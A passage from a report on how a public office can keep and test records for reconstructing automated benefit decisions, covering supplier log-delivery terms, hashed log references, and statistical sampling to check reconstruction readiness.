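Daily delivery is the most valuable of these because the office keeps what it has already received if the supplier goes out of business. It also takes storage space and gives the office more personal data to protect, so the office should ask only for what it would use in a reconstruction. The duty on subcontractors may be the hardest to obtain. A small supplier can't dictate terms to a large model provider, but it can save a copy of everything it sends to and receives from that provider.

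A supplier may object that its prompts and code are trade secrets, but the reviewer often needs much less than the supplier fears. The benefit case, for example, depended on a single setting in one night's run of one job. If the reviewer does need confidential material, the supplier can show it on its own premises or provide restricted access through a special interface, as Ezell and colleagues suggest for serious incidents.

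The signed references to log entries that Ojewale and colleagues propose are useful here too. If the office collects these references as decisions happen, including a hash of each entry, the supplier can keep the entries' contents private until a dispute arises. The reviewer can then ask for an exact entry and check that the supplier has produced the original.

### Testing readiness before a complaint

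An office can test whether its records are good enough by having a reviewer reconstruct 60 old decisions chosen at random. The reviewer should be someone who did not build the system and may not ask those who did. The office should define failure beforehand. For example, a reconstruction could fail if any of the seven questions about the decision is unanswered after two working days, unless the office had already accepted that no record could answer it.

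Suppose the reviewer succeeds every time. The office still can't conclude that it could reconstruct every decision. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5 percent of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The office can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no more than about 4.9 percent. At 40,000 decisions a month, nearly 2,000 could still be impossible to reconstruct. A single failure among the 60 would raise the limit to about 7.7 percent. To lower the limit to 1 percent, the office would need to reconstruct 299 decisions without a failure.

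The test can easily miss a smaller problem. If 2 percent of decisions were impossible to reconstruct, the office would still have about a 30 percent chance of finding no failures in a sample of 60. Random selection may also miss rare cases, such as decisions made during an outage. The office should deliberately test some of those, along with decisions close to the end of their retention period, but leave them out of the calculation because they were not chosen at random.

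A reviewer might answer all seven questions with confidence and still blame the wrong component. To measure accuracy, the office can plant dummy claims with known faults, such as a corrected payslip missing from the index, and count how often the reviewer finds the cause. It should also request records from its suppliers during the test, since a clause that promises delivery in ten days may never have been used.

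An office could use the same dummy claims to test whether the ledger is worth keeping. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that future research should study how auditors use these records and test in the field whether having them changes people's behaviour. An office could run a smaller trial by randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without the ledger, then comparing how often they find the planted fault and how long they take. It would need about 60 reconstructions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 70 to 90 percent correct at the 5 percent significance level. It would need more if a few reviewers did all the work, because results from the same person tend to be similar.
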